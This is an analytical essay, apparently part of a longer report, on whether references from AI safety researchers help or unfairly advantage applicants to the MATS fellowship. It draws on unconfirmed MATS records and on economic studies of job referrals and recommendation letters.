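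A language model recommended some applicants for particular streams, and MATS moved them into the last stage despite their composite scores. Of the 15 it recommended only for this mentor's stream, 9 (60%) ended up on some stream's list, compared with 13 of 118 (11%) for other streams. This also suggests that the mentor's separate process may account for the high rate, whether or not people had trained there. But the 15 may include some of the 14 trainees, in which case the same evidence is being counted twice.

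The mentor may not have made every choice, either, since a place on any stream's list counts. On MATS's page for the summer 2026 program, one mentor offers to interview people who tried out for another stream that couldn't take them. This works as a referral even if nobody writes a reference. The second mentor benefits from the first one's trial, and people in the trial get a chance that equally good people outside it don't.

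Fourteen other applicants provide a rough comparison. They also entered the last stage by a special route, but qualified for it by scoring in the top tenth on a coding test and had no known connection to a mentor. Streams ranked 5 of them (36%), compared with 57% of the trainees below the cutoff. With 14 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

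## Do applicants with references from the field do better once admitted?

Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization get into MATS more often, but we can't infer from this whether they make better fellows. If they do, streams that favor them are probably using real information about applicants. If they do worse than other fellows, streams may be giving places to people because of whom they know. There seems to be only one public comparison of the two groups, and it is small.

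### Ratings of 86 MATS fellows

The comparison comes from the unsigned analysis of MATS records, which MATS has not confirmed. It covers 86 fellows from cohort 9.0, the last cohort before summer 2026 and the only one with both referee labels and mentor ratings. Each fellow's rating is the average of a mentor's scores for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10.

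The 32 fellows with a safety referee had an average rating of 7.65, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. The analysis doesn't include a margin of error, but we can estimate one from its chapter *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. The middle half of this cohort's ratings there runs from 6.75 to 8.25, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.1. We used that figure for the last column below.

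| Where a referee works | Fellows | Average rating | Average of all other fellows | Difference | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University, other science or engineering | 9 | 7.90 | 7.38 | +0.52 | ±0.8 |
| AI safety organization | 32 | 7.65 | 7.31 | +0.33 | ±0.5 |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 10 | 7.44 | 7.44 | 0.00 | ±0.7 |
| Government or policy organization | 5 | 7.30 | 7.45 | −0.15 | ±1.0 |
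| Other industry | 5 | 7.15 | 7.46 | −0.31 | ±1.0 |
| AI or machine learning industry | 21 | 7.19 | 7.52 | −0.33 | ±0.5 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 40 | 7.18 | 7.67 | −0.49 | ±0.5 |

The estimated advantage for fellows with a safety referee is a third of a point, but the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. Even if the estimate is exactly right, the advantage is small, since a randomly chosen fellow with a safety referee would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen one without about 58% of the time.

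The gap for academic AI referees is larger and in the opposite direction. It is at the edge of its margin of error, and with seven comparisons there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one would look this unusual by luck. The two gaps also partly reflect the same people. Fellows could name two referees, and the 86 fellows have 126 referee-type labels (including four for unknown workplaces), so at least 40 fellows count under two types.

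This comparison is also missing seven rated fellows. The chapter on selection quality includes 93, with an average rating of 7.52, while the 86 here average about 7.44, so the missing seven must have averaged about 8.5, which is very high. If they all had safety referees, the gap would grow to about 0.5, and if none did, it would shrink to about 0.2.

### Did the reference add anything to the reviewers' scores?

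Reviewers scored applicants to cohort 9.0 on research independence, publication record, technical execution and AI safety motivation. According to the chapter *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* in the unsigned analysis, these four scores explained 18.3% of the variation in mentors' ratings among the 59 fellows with full data. Adding whether a fellow had a safety referee left the figure at 18.3%.

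This suggests that the type of referee added no information beyond the reviewers' scores, though the references themselves may still be informative. Applicants who have worked with a safety researcher often have a paper or an independent project to show for it, and reviewers could give credit for those directly. If reviewers also read the references before scoring, the scores may already reflect some of what the referees wrote, and in that case removing the references would make the scores worse.

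Even the finding that a safety referee adds nothing beyond the reviewers' scores is uncertain. Among the 86 fellows, having a safety referee explains only about 2% of the variation in ratings by itself, so it never had much to add. The unsigned analysis also doesn't report whether the gap between the two groups existed among the 59 fellows in this test. If it didn't, the reviewers' scores had no gap to explain. With so few fellows, the margin around the estimate of zero is more than half a point in either direction, so the test could easily have missed a half-point benefit beyond the reviewers' scores.

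Like the admission figures, the test also uses only the referee's workplace, not what the referee wrote.

### What do mentor evaluations measure?

Two of the four scales, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, may favor insiders. If fellows with a safety referee were no better at research but scored two thirds of a point higher on each of these two scales, their overall average would be a third of a point higher, which is the whole gap. The analysis breaks results down by scale for a coding test but not for this gap. Someone with the records could check whether these two scales explain it.

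A program that wants to reduce risks from AI has good reason to value both qualities. But the ratings measure how much a fellow knows, not how much they learned during the program. A physicist who arrives knowing nothing about AI safety and learns a lot in twelve weeks may still score lower than someone who has read about it for years. A training program should care about that difference, even if a hiring manager might not.

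Mentors didn't separate the four qualities very sharply. The unsigned analysis's chapter *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation across the scales in cohort 9.0, and for 60% to 66% in the three cohorts before it. The 69% figure corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.6 between any two scales. The chapter attributes this to a *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every specific rating. That is plausible, but good researchers may also actually know more about the field and care more about it. The ratings alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

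A halo effect, if there is one, could also raise insiders' scores on the technical scales. A mentor who enjoys talking about AI risk with a fellow may think better of the fellow's experiments. The mentor may also know the referee, whose praise could shape the mentor's view of the fellow before the program begins.

A comparison that used only the technical scales might give a different result, though. In all three cohorts with data, fellows with higher coding test scores got somewhat lower ratings for mission alignment (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Coding scores were more weakly correlated with ratings for domain skill (−0.06, −0.12 and +0.08).

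Application data generally predict these ratings poorly. In the unsigned analysis's table, they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts. The usual correction for fitting many features to few people would lower those shares to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%, assuming five features in the first cohort and nine in the other two. The analysis doesn't mention making this correction. Its overview, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, also lists 37 and 58 fellows for the first two cohorts, while the chapter itself lists 57 and 67.

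Low figures like these may mean that applications contain little useful information, or that the ratings are noisy. Even an excellent reference can't predict noisy ratings well. One sign of noise would be disagreement with another measure of the same fellows, such as the grades reviewers give to the research plan each fellow writes during MATS. In cohort 9.0, the correlation between these grades and mentors' ratings was only 0.06, according to the chapter *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* in the unsigned analysis. It was 0.23 and 0.11 in the two cohorts before. The plan grades may measure something different, such as whether a project would reduce risk, so the low correlations don't prove that either measure is bad. Nobody has published the plan grades by type of referee.

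Publications would be a more independent measure, because they don't depend on a mentor's impression, but it was too early to use them for this cohort. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a chapter of the unsigned analysis, found that only 12 of 87 fellows had published anything after about six months. In some earlier groups, more than three quarters of fellows eventually published. Comparing publication counts by type of referee in a year or two would be useful, although some kinds of research lead to papers more readily than others, and insiders may have more co-authors to help them.

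### How selection can hide a useful signal

Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, which can make a useful signal look worthless. In an invented example, a program has 200 applicants, and a safety referee and a strong work sample both predict better performance. The table gives the number of applicants of each kind and the rating they would get as fellows.

| | Safety referee | No safety referee |
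|---|---|---|
| Strong work sample | 20 applicants, rating 9 | 20 applicants, rating 8 |
| Ordinary work sample | 20 applicants, rating 7 | 140 applicants, rating 6 |

Among all applicants, those with a safety referee would average 8.0 and the others 6.25. Suppose the program admits everyone who has a safety referee, a strong sample or both. The 40 fellows with a safety referee average 8.0, and so do the 20 without one, who were all admitted for their strong samples. The program would see no difference between the groups and might conclude that referees don't matter.

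The relation can even reverse. If only 10 of the 40 applicants with a safety referee had strong samples, fellows with a safety referee would average 7.5, half a point below fellows without one but still well above the average applicant without one.

Statisticians call this problem *range restriction*, and it has a long history in university admissions. In *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, Small (2017) used computer simulations to study the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. In the simulations, the correlations between students' characteristics and their later performance depended as much on how the university had selected the students as on any causal relationship among applicants.

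Selection may have hidden the value of MATS's coding test. In the unsigned analysis's chapter *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, test scores predicted admission fairly well in three cohorts, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78. Among the people admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02). The analysis calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That might be right, but it doesn't follow from these numbers. People admitted with poor scores probably had other strengths, so the correlation among those admitted could be near zero even if the test were moderately useful for the whole applicant pool.

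Another chapter of the analysis, *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, acknowledges this problem. The composite score had almost no correlation with results on a separate take-home test among the 87 applicants who completed it, but the chapter notes that the correlation would probably be higher in the full population.

If streams in cohort 9.0 favored applicants with a safety referee, fellows without one had to be impressive in other ways to get in. The gap of a third of a point would then probably understate how much having a safety referee indicates about an ordinary applicant. We can't say by how much, because we don't know how strongly streams favored those applicants.

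### Why a higher average doesn't rule out a lower bar

Critics worry that insiders get in with weaker applications. Insiders who got in did slightly better than everyone else admitted, which might seem to show that they weren't held to a lower standard. Economists call this an *outcome test*, an idea of Gary Becker's. For example, if minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank seems to be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants.

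However, an average includes everyone above the admissions bar, even though the bar mainly affects applicants close to it. In another invented example, a program can predict exactly what rating each applicant would get as a fellow.

| Rating as a fellow | Insiders who apply | Outsiders who apply |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 |

If the program admits everyone who would get at least a 7, insiders average 8.0 and outsiders average 7.4. The bar is the same, but more of the insiders are well above it. If the program then lowers the bar to 6 for insiders only, their average falls to 7.6, which is still higher than the outsiders' average, even though the program now admits five insiders who would get a 6 and rejects thirty outsiders who would do just as well.

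In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed a test that estimates the bar for each group together with the spread of people around it. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the simple comparison of averages can give misleading results there. Their method needs far more data than a fellowship has.

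*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) proposes a less demanding approach that uses decision rates and success rates together. If one group gets in more often and then does worse, both facts suggest that it faced a lower bar. Applicants with safety referees got in more often but did slightly better, so this test doesn't settle whether they faced a lower bar.

In the unsigned analysis's counts for summer 2026, streams ranked applicants with an academic AI referee slightly more often than applicants with only other kinds of referee. In cohort 9.0, fellows with an academic AI referee got lower ratings. Surprisingly, these two facts together suggest that if any applicants faced a lower bar, it was those with a machine learning professor as referee rather than the field's insiders.

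 This deserves little weight, since the two figures come from different cohorts and both differences could be chance.

### What each side would need to find

A comparison would support the use of references only if fellows with strong assessments from safety researchers did better than fellows without them whom reviewers had scored equally well. The advantage should appear in research execution as well as in knowledge of the field, and the person judging it should preferably not know the referee.

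To support the claim that applicants with a safety referee face a lower bar, a study would have to show that, among people who only just got in, those with such a referee do worse than those without one. A program could ignore references without losing useful information only if they added nothing to the other evidence, and a study would need a margin of error narrow enough to rule out a useful contribution to show this.

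The cohort 9.0 comparison doesn't meet any of these standards. Its raw averages slightly favor the defenders of references. They also make it unlikely that safety referees bring in fellows who are much worse on average, which is a strong version of the critics' case, at least if mentors rate outsiders reasonably fairly. The comparison provides no information about people near the bar.

More data would help with some of this. MATS would need ratings for about 380 fellows, or three to four cohorts of the current size, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a third of a point. The summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet when the unsigned analysis appeared.

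Testing for a lower bar would take longer. MATS could use the streams' ranked lists to find the fellows who only just got in. If these were the bottom quarter of a cohort of 126, there would be about 32, perhaps eight of them with a safety referee. The margin of error would be about 0.9 points, so MATS would have to combine many cohorts to detect anything but a very large difference.

### Data from other programs

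No other AI safety fellowship appears to have published ratings of its fellows by type of referee. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, but it relies on LinkedIn profiles, which can show where people work now but not who recommended them. It also uses AI tools and quick personal judgments to classify who works in AI safety.

The nearest parallel comes from Yale's student effective altruism group, which interviewed applicants to its introductory fellowship and later checked whether interview scores predicted how involved the fellows became. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports correlations for four cohorts. Two were negative, and the highest was 0.10. The group had advised other groups to be selective, but it tentatively withdrew that advice for groups with room for more fellows.

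The results are very uncertain. For summer 2020, the 95% range for the correlation runs from −0.60 to 0.51, so the interview could have been useless or very good. Commenters also raised range restriction. One pointed out that height has little to do with pay among professional basketball players, even though teams are right to prefer tall people. The organizers replied that they had rejected few applicants in some rounds, so the problem should have been smaller there.

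Becoming active in a student group is also very different from doing good research, and the study didn't cover references. It is more useful as an example of how to check a selection method. In a later round, the Yale group admitted everyone it interviewed, which would let it compare how high and low scorers did, but a program with twenty applicants for every place can't do that.

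## What studies of referrals and letters outside AI safety found

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on references or referrals in AI safety admissions. Economists have run several in other settings, and in some they could hire every applicant and see how each one performed, which a selective fellowship can't do. The subjects include online freelancers, workers in Kolkata, survey interviewers in Malawi and applicants to doctoral programs in economics. None of these people do quite what a fellow does, so some of the results are more relevant to fellowships than others.

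### What happened when an employer hired everyone

Employers tend to prefer referred workers even when other applicants look just as good on paper. To find out why, Pallais and Sands ran three field experiments in an online labor market (*Why the Referential Treatment?*, 2016). The experiments involved 1,266 people in the Philippines and the United States (J-PAL, *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*). According to an earlier draft (Pallais, 2014), Pallais hired some workers, asked them to refer others, and then hired everyone who applied, with or without a referral.

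In *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands hired everyone, which avoids the range restriction that makes MATS mentors' ratings so hard to interpret. Referred workers performed better and were less likely to leave. Referrals also predicted performance and persistence beyond what workers' visible characteristics could. Pallais and Sands attribute part of the difference to selection, because referred workers did better even when they had no contact with their referrers on the job. They found no evidence that referred workers tried harder for their referrers' sake.

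Referred workers did especially well when they worked directly with the person who had referred them. Similarly, when a mentor takes on a former student, as the MATS mentor with 23 trainees did, the student may do well partly because the two already know how to work together. Another mentor who took the same student on a colleague's recommendation wouldn't get that benefit.

The experiments support the claim that people know useful things about their acquaintances that an application leaves out. But an online freelancer usually gets a defined task, while a fellow has to work out which question to ask. Retention also matters less to a fellowship that lasts only a few months. A program like MATS already has test results, work samples and interviews, which may reveal some of what a referrer knows.

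Personnel records from nine large firms in trucking, high-tech and call centers show smaller benefits from referrals. Referred applicants had similar skills on paper to other applicants but were more likely to get an offer and to accept it. Once hired, they were much less likely to quit. They were about as productive as other workers on most measures, but referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred high-tech workers produced more patents.

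Patents are the closest of these measures to research output, so the high-tech result is weak evidence in favor of using references. But these firms chose whom to hire, so their records have the same selection problem as MATS's. An employee who refers a friend also usually knows what working for the employer involves, while an academic referee may know the applicant well but know little about what an AI safety fellowship involves.

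### Who can identify a good candidate?

In *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, Beaman and Magruder (2012) tested whether people can pick out able acquaintances and whether they bother to. They recruited 561 men from households in Kolkata and paid each of them 135 rupees, more than a typical day's income, to fill in a survey and solve four logic puzzles with colored squares. They then offered each man more money to bring back a male friend or relative who would be good at the same task.

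The researchers set each referrer's payment at random. Some men would get a flat fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees, and others would get 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50, depending on how well the person they brought did. When the two men arrived, the researchers told them both that the referrer would get the full bonus regardless of the score. The person solving the puzzles therefore had no reason to try harder for the referrer's sake, and any difference in scores should come from whom the referrer had chosen.

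About 72% of the men returned with someone. With the larger bonus, the share who referred a coworker rose from about 13% to 21%, and the share who referred a relative fell from about 15% to 8%, although the fall could be due to chance. Relatives were more likely than coworkers to exchange gifts and loans with the referrer, so a man who referred a coworker instead of a relative may have given up a favor.

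Average scores didn't improve, however. Only men who had done well on the puzzles found better candidates when their bonus depended on how the candidate did. Under a flat fee, a referrer whose own score was one standard deviation higher brought someone who scored only about 0.04 standard deviations higher. With the larger bonus, the difference was about 0.41. The estimated effect of the bonus on able referrers' choices hardly changed when Beaman and Magruder adjusted for the referred men's age, education, occupation, income and results on two cognitive tests. So these referrers seem to have used information that would be hard to find in a résumé.

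The men also predicted how many of the four puzzles their referral would solve. Men whom high scorers expected to solve all four did about 0.8 standard deviations better than those they expected to solve none. Low scorers' predictions had almost no relation to the results. The slopes were 0.19 standard deviations per predicted puzzle for high scorers and 0.03 for low scorers, but given the margins of error, the difference could easily be chance.

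MATS's interviewees trusted known AI safety researchers more than ordinary professors. The Kolkata results give this some support, because people who are good at a task may be better at recognizing others who are. But the men who chose well in Kolkata stood out for their skill at the puzzles, not their connections, so an excellent machine learning researcher with no ties to AI safety might also be a good judge of a fellow's technical ability.

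The incentives also differ, since no fellowship appears to pay referees according to how the fellow does. Beaman and Magruder say their bonus can stand in for the motives of a long-term employee, whose reputation suffers after a bad referral. A researcher who recommends people to MATS every year has a similar reason to be careful. The study's task differs even more from a fellowship, because it was a few logic puzzles that took a couple of hours at most and had correct answers.

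The fellowship bounties described earlier mostly pay for an accepted applicant, and larger bounties may not attract better applicants. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) randomly introduced referral programs in a grocery chain and found that larger bonuses brought somewhat more referrals, but of lower quality. A fellowship that screens everyone carefully can reject weaker applicants, so the main drawback may be the extra reviewing.

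### Whom do people refer?

Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018), in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, studied what happens when people can refer either sex, whereas everyone in the Kolkata experiment had to refer a man. They worked with a research organization in Malawi that was recruiting survey interviewers and wanted more women. Applicants who responded to posted flyers took a written test and did a practice interview, in which an experienced interviewer playing the respondent gave some implausible answers for them to catch. The applicants could then earn a fee by referring a friend or relative.

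The researchers told some applicants to refer a man, some to refer a woman, and let others refer either. Women made up 38% of those who responded to the flyers but only 30% of the people whom applicants referred when free to choose. Most of the drop came from men, 77% of whom referred another man. Women referred other women 43% of the time.

The men knew suitable women. Of those required to refer a woman, 84% referred someone, the same share as among those required to refer a man. The women referred were as likely to qualify for the job as the men referred by the second group. So referrals can exclude qualified outsiders even when referrers know them, because referrers think of other people first.

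If each group of recruits referred the next and these rates held, the share of women would fall from 38% to about 31% in the next group and level off at about 29%, assuming that men and women refer people equally often. The share would fall by roughly a quarter overall, with about four-fifths of the drop in the first round.

Rewarding good referrals didn't lead men to refer more women. Some applicants were offered a fixed fee, and others could earn a bonus worth about two-thirds of a day's wage if their referral qualified. Men who could refer either a man or a woman chose women 23% of the time with the fixed fee and 21% with the bonus. The bonus did improve the quality of referrals from those who had to refer a man. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2013), an earlier draft of the study, suggests that men knew less about women's abilities and got more social benefit from referring other men.

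Referrals don't always disadvantage women. Beaman and colleagues mention an American call center where men missed out on referrals instead. The habit of referring people like oneself probably carries over to AI safety. Someone active on LessWrong who sees a call for applicants may think first of others on the forum, even if they also know a good physicist who has never visited it.

We don't know how strong this habit is in AI safety, and we can't infer it from a figure for men and women in Malawi. The referrers there were also applicants, so they might have avoided naming a strong competitor. The researchers tried to test this by making the competition more obvious to some of them. They found no evidence that doing so lowered the quality of referrals, but the estimates were noisy. The study measured who qualified for a job but not how well they later did it. It is more informative about calls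 to "share this with a friend" than about references, since a referral in Malawi only brought a person in to be tested.

### Whose letters count in economics admissions?

Doctoral admissions resemble fellowship admissions much more than hiring for any of these jobs does. Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, examined 6,320 applications to a leading economics program between 2013 and 2019. They also tracked which applicants entered any top-ten program and, for the earlier years, which later became professors at leading departments.

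Each applicant had at least three referees, who each wrote a letter and rated the applicant on four qualities. More than half of the ratings put the applicant in the top 5% of the referee's comparison group. MATS's interviewees complained about the same thing in academic references. The researchers combined the ratings with features of the letters, such as their length and certain kinds of words, into one score. A difference of one standard deviation in this score had about 42% more weight in admission than the same difference in a score based on the GRE, the standard graduate admissions test.

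Applicants whose letters used more words such as "outstanding" were more likely to be admitted, but those whose letters used more positive words in general were less likely to be. Committees seem to have discounted some of the praise. Different referees could also rate the same applicant very differently, so the ratings were a noisy signal even for a careful committee.

#### Referees who write more than one letter

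Bai and colleagues compared referees who wrote one letter in the seven years with "prolific" referees, who wrote two or more. Prolific referees made up 31% of referees but wrote 63% of the letters. The table shows how applicants with three referees fared. The last column gives the chance, calculated from the study's statistical model, that an applicant with average test and reference scores would enter a top-ten program.

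| Number of prolific referees | Applicants' average test score (in standard deviations from the overall average) | Chance of admission with average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.59 | 4% |
| One | −0.12 | 8% |
| Two | 0.10 | 14% |
| Three | 0.22 | 16% |

Applicants with prolific referees had better test scores, which explains some of their success. But among applicants with average scores, the predicted chance of admission was still four times as high with three prolific referees as with none.

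The researchers argue that prolific referees are also more informative. Their ratings rose by 0.22 percentile points for each point of an applicant's test score, compared with 0.16 for other referees. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, test scores explained only about 4% of the variation in either group's ratings. Committees also already have the test scores, so a rating that follows them more closely isn't necessarily better evidence of research ability.

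Comparisons between applicants with the same referee provide better evidence. Applicants rated above their referee's usual level were more likely to get in, even after adjusting for the rating itself. We would expect this if committees used calibrated referees in the way described earlier. But Bai and colleagues caution that committees may not have noticed that a rating was high for that referee, and may have formed the same impression from something else in the application.

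Calibration probably explains only part of the result. A referee could count as prolific with only two letters in seven years, which is hardly enough for a committee to learn their standards. Prolific referees were also better known. Among those who wrote five or more letters, 54% were in the top tenth of a widely used ranking of economists, compared with 12% of those who wrote one. The study can't fully separate trust in a referee's judgment from deference to a famous name.

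#### Did the applicants with good references succeed?

Better reference scores at admission predicted better jobs five to six years later. This held even among students from PhD programs of similar rank, for whom test scores no longer clearly predicted jobs. The departments that hired them hadn't seen the original applications, so the letters couldn't have influenced them directly.

The evidence on prolific referees themselves is weaker. Applicants with two or three prolific referees were more likely to become assistant professors at a top-ten department, but the advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the model included the rank of their PhD program. Prolific referees may therefore have helped mostly by getting applicants into higher-ranked programs. Only 52 of the 2,456 applicants in this part of the study became assistant professors at a top-ten department.

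Bai and colleagues say that applicants with prolific referees would have done poorly on the job market if committees had simply favored them for their referees, and found no sign of this. But this is an outcome test, and a group admitted under a lower standard can still do well on average, as in the last section's example. Academic hiring also depends on letters and reputation, so a well-connected student may have an advantage both in admissions and on the job market.

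#### What this implies for applicants without such a referee

A professor can get to know only a limited number of students well enough to judge them, so influential letters are scarce, and access to them is uneven. In the study, 4% of applicants from the Ivy League and four similar universities had no prolific referee, and 48% had three. When applicants were divided into four groups by sex and citizenship, the share with no prolific referee ranged from 11% to 17%.

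An able student at a less famous university can therefore lose out because the committee gives less weight to equally enthusiastic praise from the student's referee. The student has also had less chance to work with someone whose praise would count for more. As in the earlier examples of insiders and outsiders, this can happen even if every committee uses its information sensibly.

Bai and colleagues expect that better information about applicants would help those without prolific referees. They point to Colombia, where the government introduced a national exam for students finishing college. Graduating from an elite college then mattered less in the labor market, because the exam gave strong students from other colleges another way to show their ability.

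Much of this applies to AI safety. In both settings, people are learning to do research, referees are unpaid, and the researchers whom programs know can supervise only a few people. But a doctorate lasts years, so a doctoral program has more reason to care about who can eventually become a professor than about who can finish a project in twelve weeks. Economists also agree unusually well on which departments are best, which makes a top job a clearer measure of success than any in AI safety. Because the study is observational, it can't show what would happen if an applicant replaced an unknown referee with a known one and changed nothing else.

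### When Berkeley invited letters

In the admissions cycle that began in November 2016, the University of California, Berkeley invited a subset of its undergraduate applicants to submit optional letters of recommendation. It had never asked undergraduate applicants for letters before. Some people at Berkeley thought letters would help it choose among a growing number of strong applicants, but others feared that disadvantaged students wouldn't know adults who could write good ones. California Policy Lab's *Letters of Recommendation at UC Berkeley* describes the pilot.

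The researchers compared the scores applications received when readers could see the letters with the scores from a parallel process in which readers couldn't. This is a good test because the applicants are the same and only the readers' access to the letters differs. The researchers also compared similar students on either side of the cutoff for getting an invitation.

Inviting applicants to send letters of recommendation made the admitted class more diverse, even though many didn't send any. California Policy Lab looked at applicants from low-income families, low-scoring high schools, and underrepresented racial and ethnic groups, and at those whose parents hadn't attended college. Readers judged these applicants more favorably when letters were available, and their chances of admission rose, mainly for those with middling academic records.

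The benefit got smaller as the letters got stronger, which is a little surprising. Perhaps the students with the strongest letters already had excellent records, so readers learned less from the letters. A teacher's explanation of a difficult year might matter more for a student with average grades for the pool.

Letters therefore did not favor the privileged at Berkeley. But Berkeley asked for letters from teachers and guidance counselors, whom most high school students can approach, and its readers had no particular reason to look for a few famous names. Berkeley also made the letters optional, whereas some fellowships require references.

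A fellowship that treats a supportive letter from any former supervisor as useful evidence is roughly like Berkeley, while one that mainly looks for letters from AI safety researchers it knows is closer to the economics programs. In the unsigned and unconfirmed analysis of MATS records, few applicants had a referee at an AI safety organization, so most of them probably could not get such a letter.

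The pilot also provides little evidence on whether letters improve selection, because it measured readers' scores and admission decisions, not how students did at Berkeley. Readers may have become fairer to disadvantaged applicants, or been moved by sympathetic letters that didn't predict how they would do. Some evidence comes from an experiment in South Africa, which, according to Bai and colleagues, found that reference letters made employers more likely to respond to job-seekers and helped them pick more able ones.

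### Where the studies agree and clash

In these studies, some people knew things about a candidate that an application didn't show, but how often employers benefited from that knowledge varied. In the online labor market, referred workers did better on average. In Kolkata, only referrers who were good at the task found better people, and only when their pay depended on doing so. The difference may come from the referrers' motives, because the men in Kolkata were referring someone for a single short job and had no reputation with the employer to protect.

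The evidence on paying referrers is also mixed. In the grocery chain, larger bonuses lowered the quality of referrals. In Kolkata, raising the flat fee from 60 to 110 rupees had no clear effect on how well the referred men did, but the margin of error was about a third of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Paying referrers based on how well their referrals performed helped some of them choose better in both Kolkata and Malawi, but it did not increase the share of women among the people men referred.

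The findings seem to conflict most on diversity, since referrals in Malawi reduced the share of women while letters at Berkeley helped disadvantaged students. An employer's contact chooses whom to refer, and everyone else they know misses out, whereas applicants choose whom to ask for a letter. Letters therefore let applicants the employer doesn't know present evidence, unless the only letters that count come from people those applicants can't reach, as often happened in economics.

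*The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries* (Hoffman, 2017), a research review, lists lower turnover and possibly higher productivity among the benefits of referrals, and nepotism and harm to underrepresented minorities among the drawbacks. A fellowship could have both benefits and drawbacks if its referees were right about nearly everyone they recommended but most able applicants had nobody to recommend them.

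The best experiments are still hard to apply to fellowships because they studied the work least like research. Short online tasks made it affordable to hire everyone, and puzzles were easy to score. The economics study followed people into research careers, but it could not assign their referees at random. None of these studies randomly assigned trusted referees to some applicants and then had all the applicants' research judged by people who didn't know who had one.

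## Ways to use references without penalising people who lack them

Programs can keep using references but change how they collect and read them. People who take this middle position accept that a former colleague may know something an application can't show, and that most applicants have no colleague whose judgment the program knows how to interpret.

### Asking every referee the same questions

The employers MATS interviewed wanted fellows to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor. MATS suggests it cover qualities such as research taste, execution speed, communication quality and independence. Asking every mentor the same questions makes the evaluations easier to compare, and an organization that sees many evaluations can learn how each mentor uses the rating scale.

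Only people who have already got into a program can have such an evaluation. For everyone else, it matters whether referees outside the field can answer the questions on the form MATS sends them. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes applying with references from a manager at an insurance company and a professor from a project unrelated to AI safety. Either referee could explain what yeedrag did when an experiment failed, but not how yeedrag compared with past MATS fellows. yeedrag got offers from Astra, ERA and SPAR but not from MATS, so a referee from the field isn't always necessary.

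A short form takes little effort to fill in, but it doesn't stop referees from exaggerating. The referees in the economics study also used fixed scales, and more than half of their ratings put the applicant in the top 5%. MATS mentors might become more generous if they knew that employers would see their ratings.

Separate scales may provide less information than they seem to, since mentors' ratings of different qualities mostly rise and fall together. After ERA's 2023 round, its *Hiring Retrospective* proposed a remedy for a similar problem with application forms, in which one person marks every applicant's answer to the first question, another marks the second, and so on. A marker who liked one answer then couldn't carry that impression over to the same applicant's next answer. A mentor could likewise rate all their fellows on independence before moving on to communication, but MATS has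 about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so many mentors have only one or two people to rate.

### Reading references after scoring the work

A reviewer who sees a famous referee's name first may read the rest of the application more kindly. To prevent this, a program can have reviewers score the application before they open the references. They can still change the score afterwards, but the program will have a record of how much the references changed it.

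Some programs, such as ERA, already check references late in the process. GovAI checks them in the third round, after a written application and a paid work test (*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*). yeedrag reports that SPAR and three other programs didn't ask for references. Astra required two, although its public page doesn't mention references, and let applicants reuse the ones they had given MATS.

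Late checks also save referees' time. Summer 2026 applicants to MATS named at least 3,172 referees, based on counts in the unsigned analysis of MATS records. If each referee spent ten minutes on a form, the total would be about 530 hours. Contacting referees only for the 189 applicants whom streams ranked would take at most 63 hours.

No program appears to have published a test of whether reading order changes its decisions. Even if the order matters, reading references last removes only the bias from seeing the name early. An outsider with the same score as an endorsed insider still has no useful reference to add.

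### Holding places for people without a referee in the field

A program could go further and reserve some places for applicants who have no referee in AI safety. The earlier example, in which 200 insiders and 800 outsiders compete for 20 places with the same referees and the same test, shows roughly what the program would give up by doing this.

| How the program fills 20 places | Outsiders admitted | Strong fellows, on average |
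|---|---|---|
| Takes endorsed insiders and uses the test to choose among them | 0 | 11.6 |
| Holds five places for outsiders who pass the test, and fills the rest as above | 5 | 10.8 |
| Rejects everyone who fails the test, then takes endorsed insiders, then outsiders | 9 | 10.2 |

By holding five places for outsiders, the program would lose less than one strong fellow on average. It would also find out how outsiders do, which it can't learn if it rejects them all. The loss would be smaller if the program learned more about outsiders before choosing, for example by offering a second test to people without a usable reference. If that test were as good as the first and its errors were unrelated, an outsider who passed both would have a 38% chance of being strong, slightly better than the 36% for an endorsed insider who failed the first. However, outsiders would have to do more work to apply.

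Applicants might also hide their connections to qualify. ERA faced a similar problem when it considered favoring people with no good alternative for the summer. It decided not to ask about alternatives because applicants would have had a reason to make theirs sound worse. An applicant who knows a safety researcher could list a professor instead, so a program would need to look at work history as well as the names on the form.

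No AI safety program appears to hold places in this way. The closest parallel is MATS's special route for people with high coding-test scores. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, an unsigned analysis, concludes that this route "added clear value" because streams ranked five of the 14 people who took it and none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced normally.

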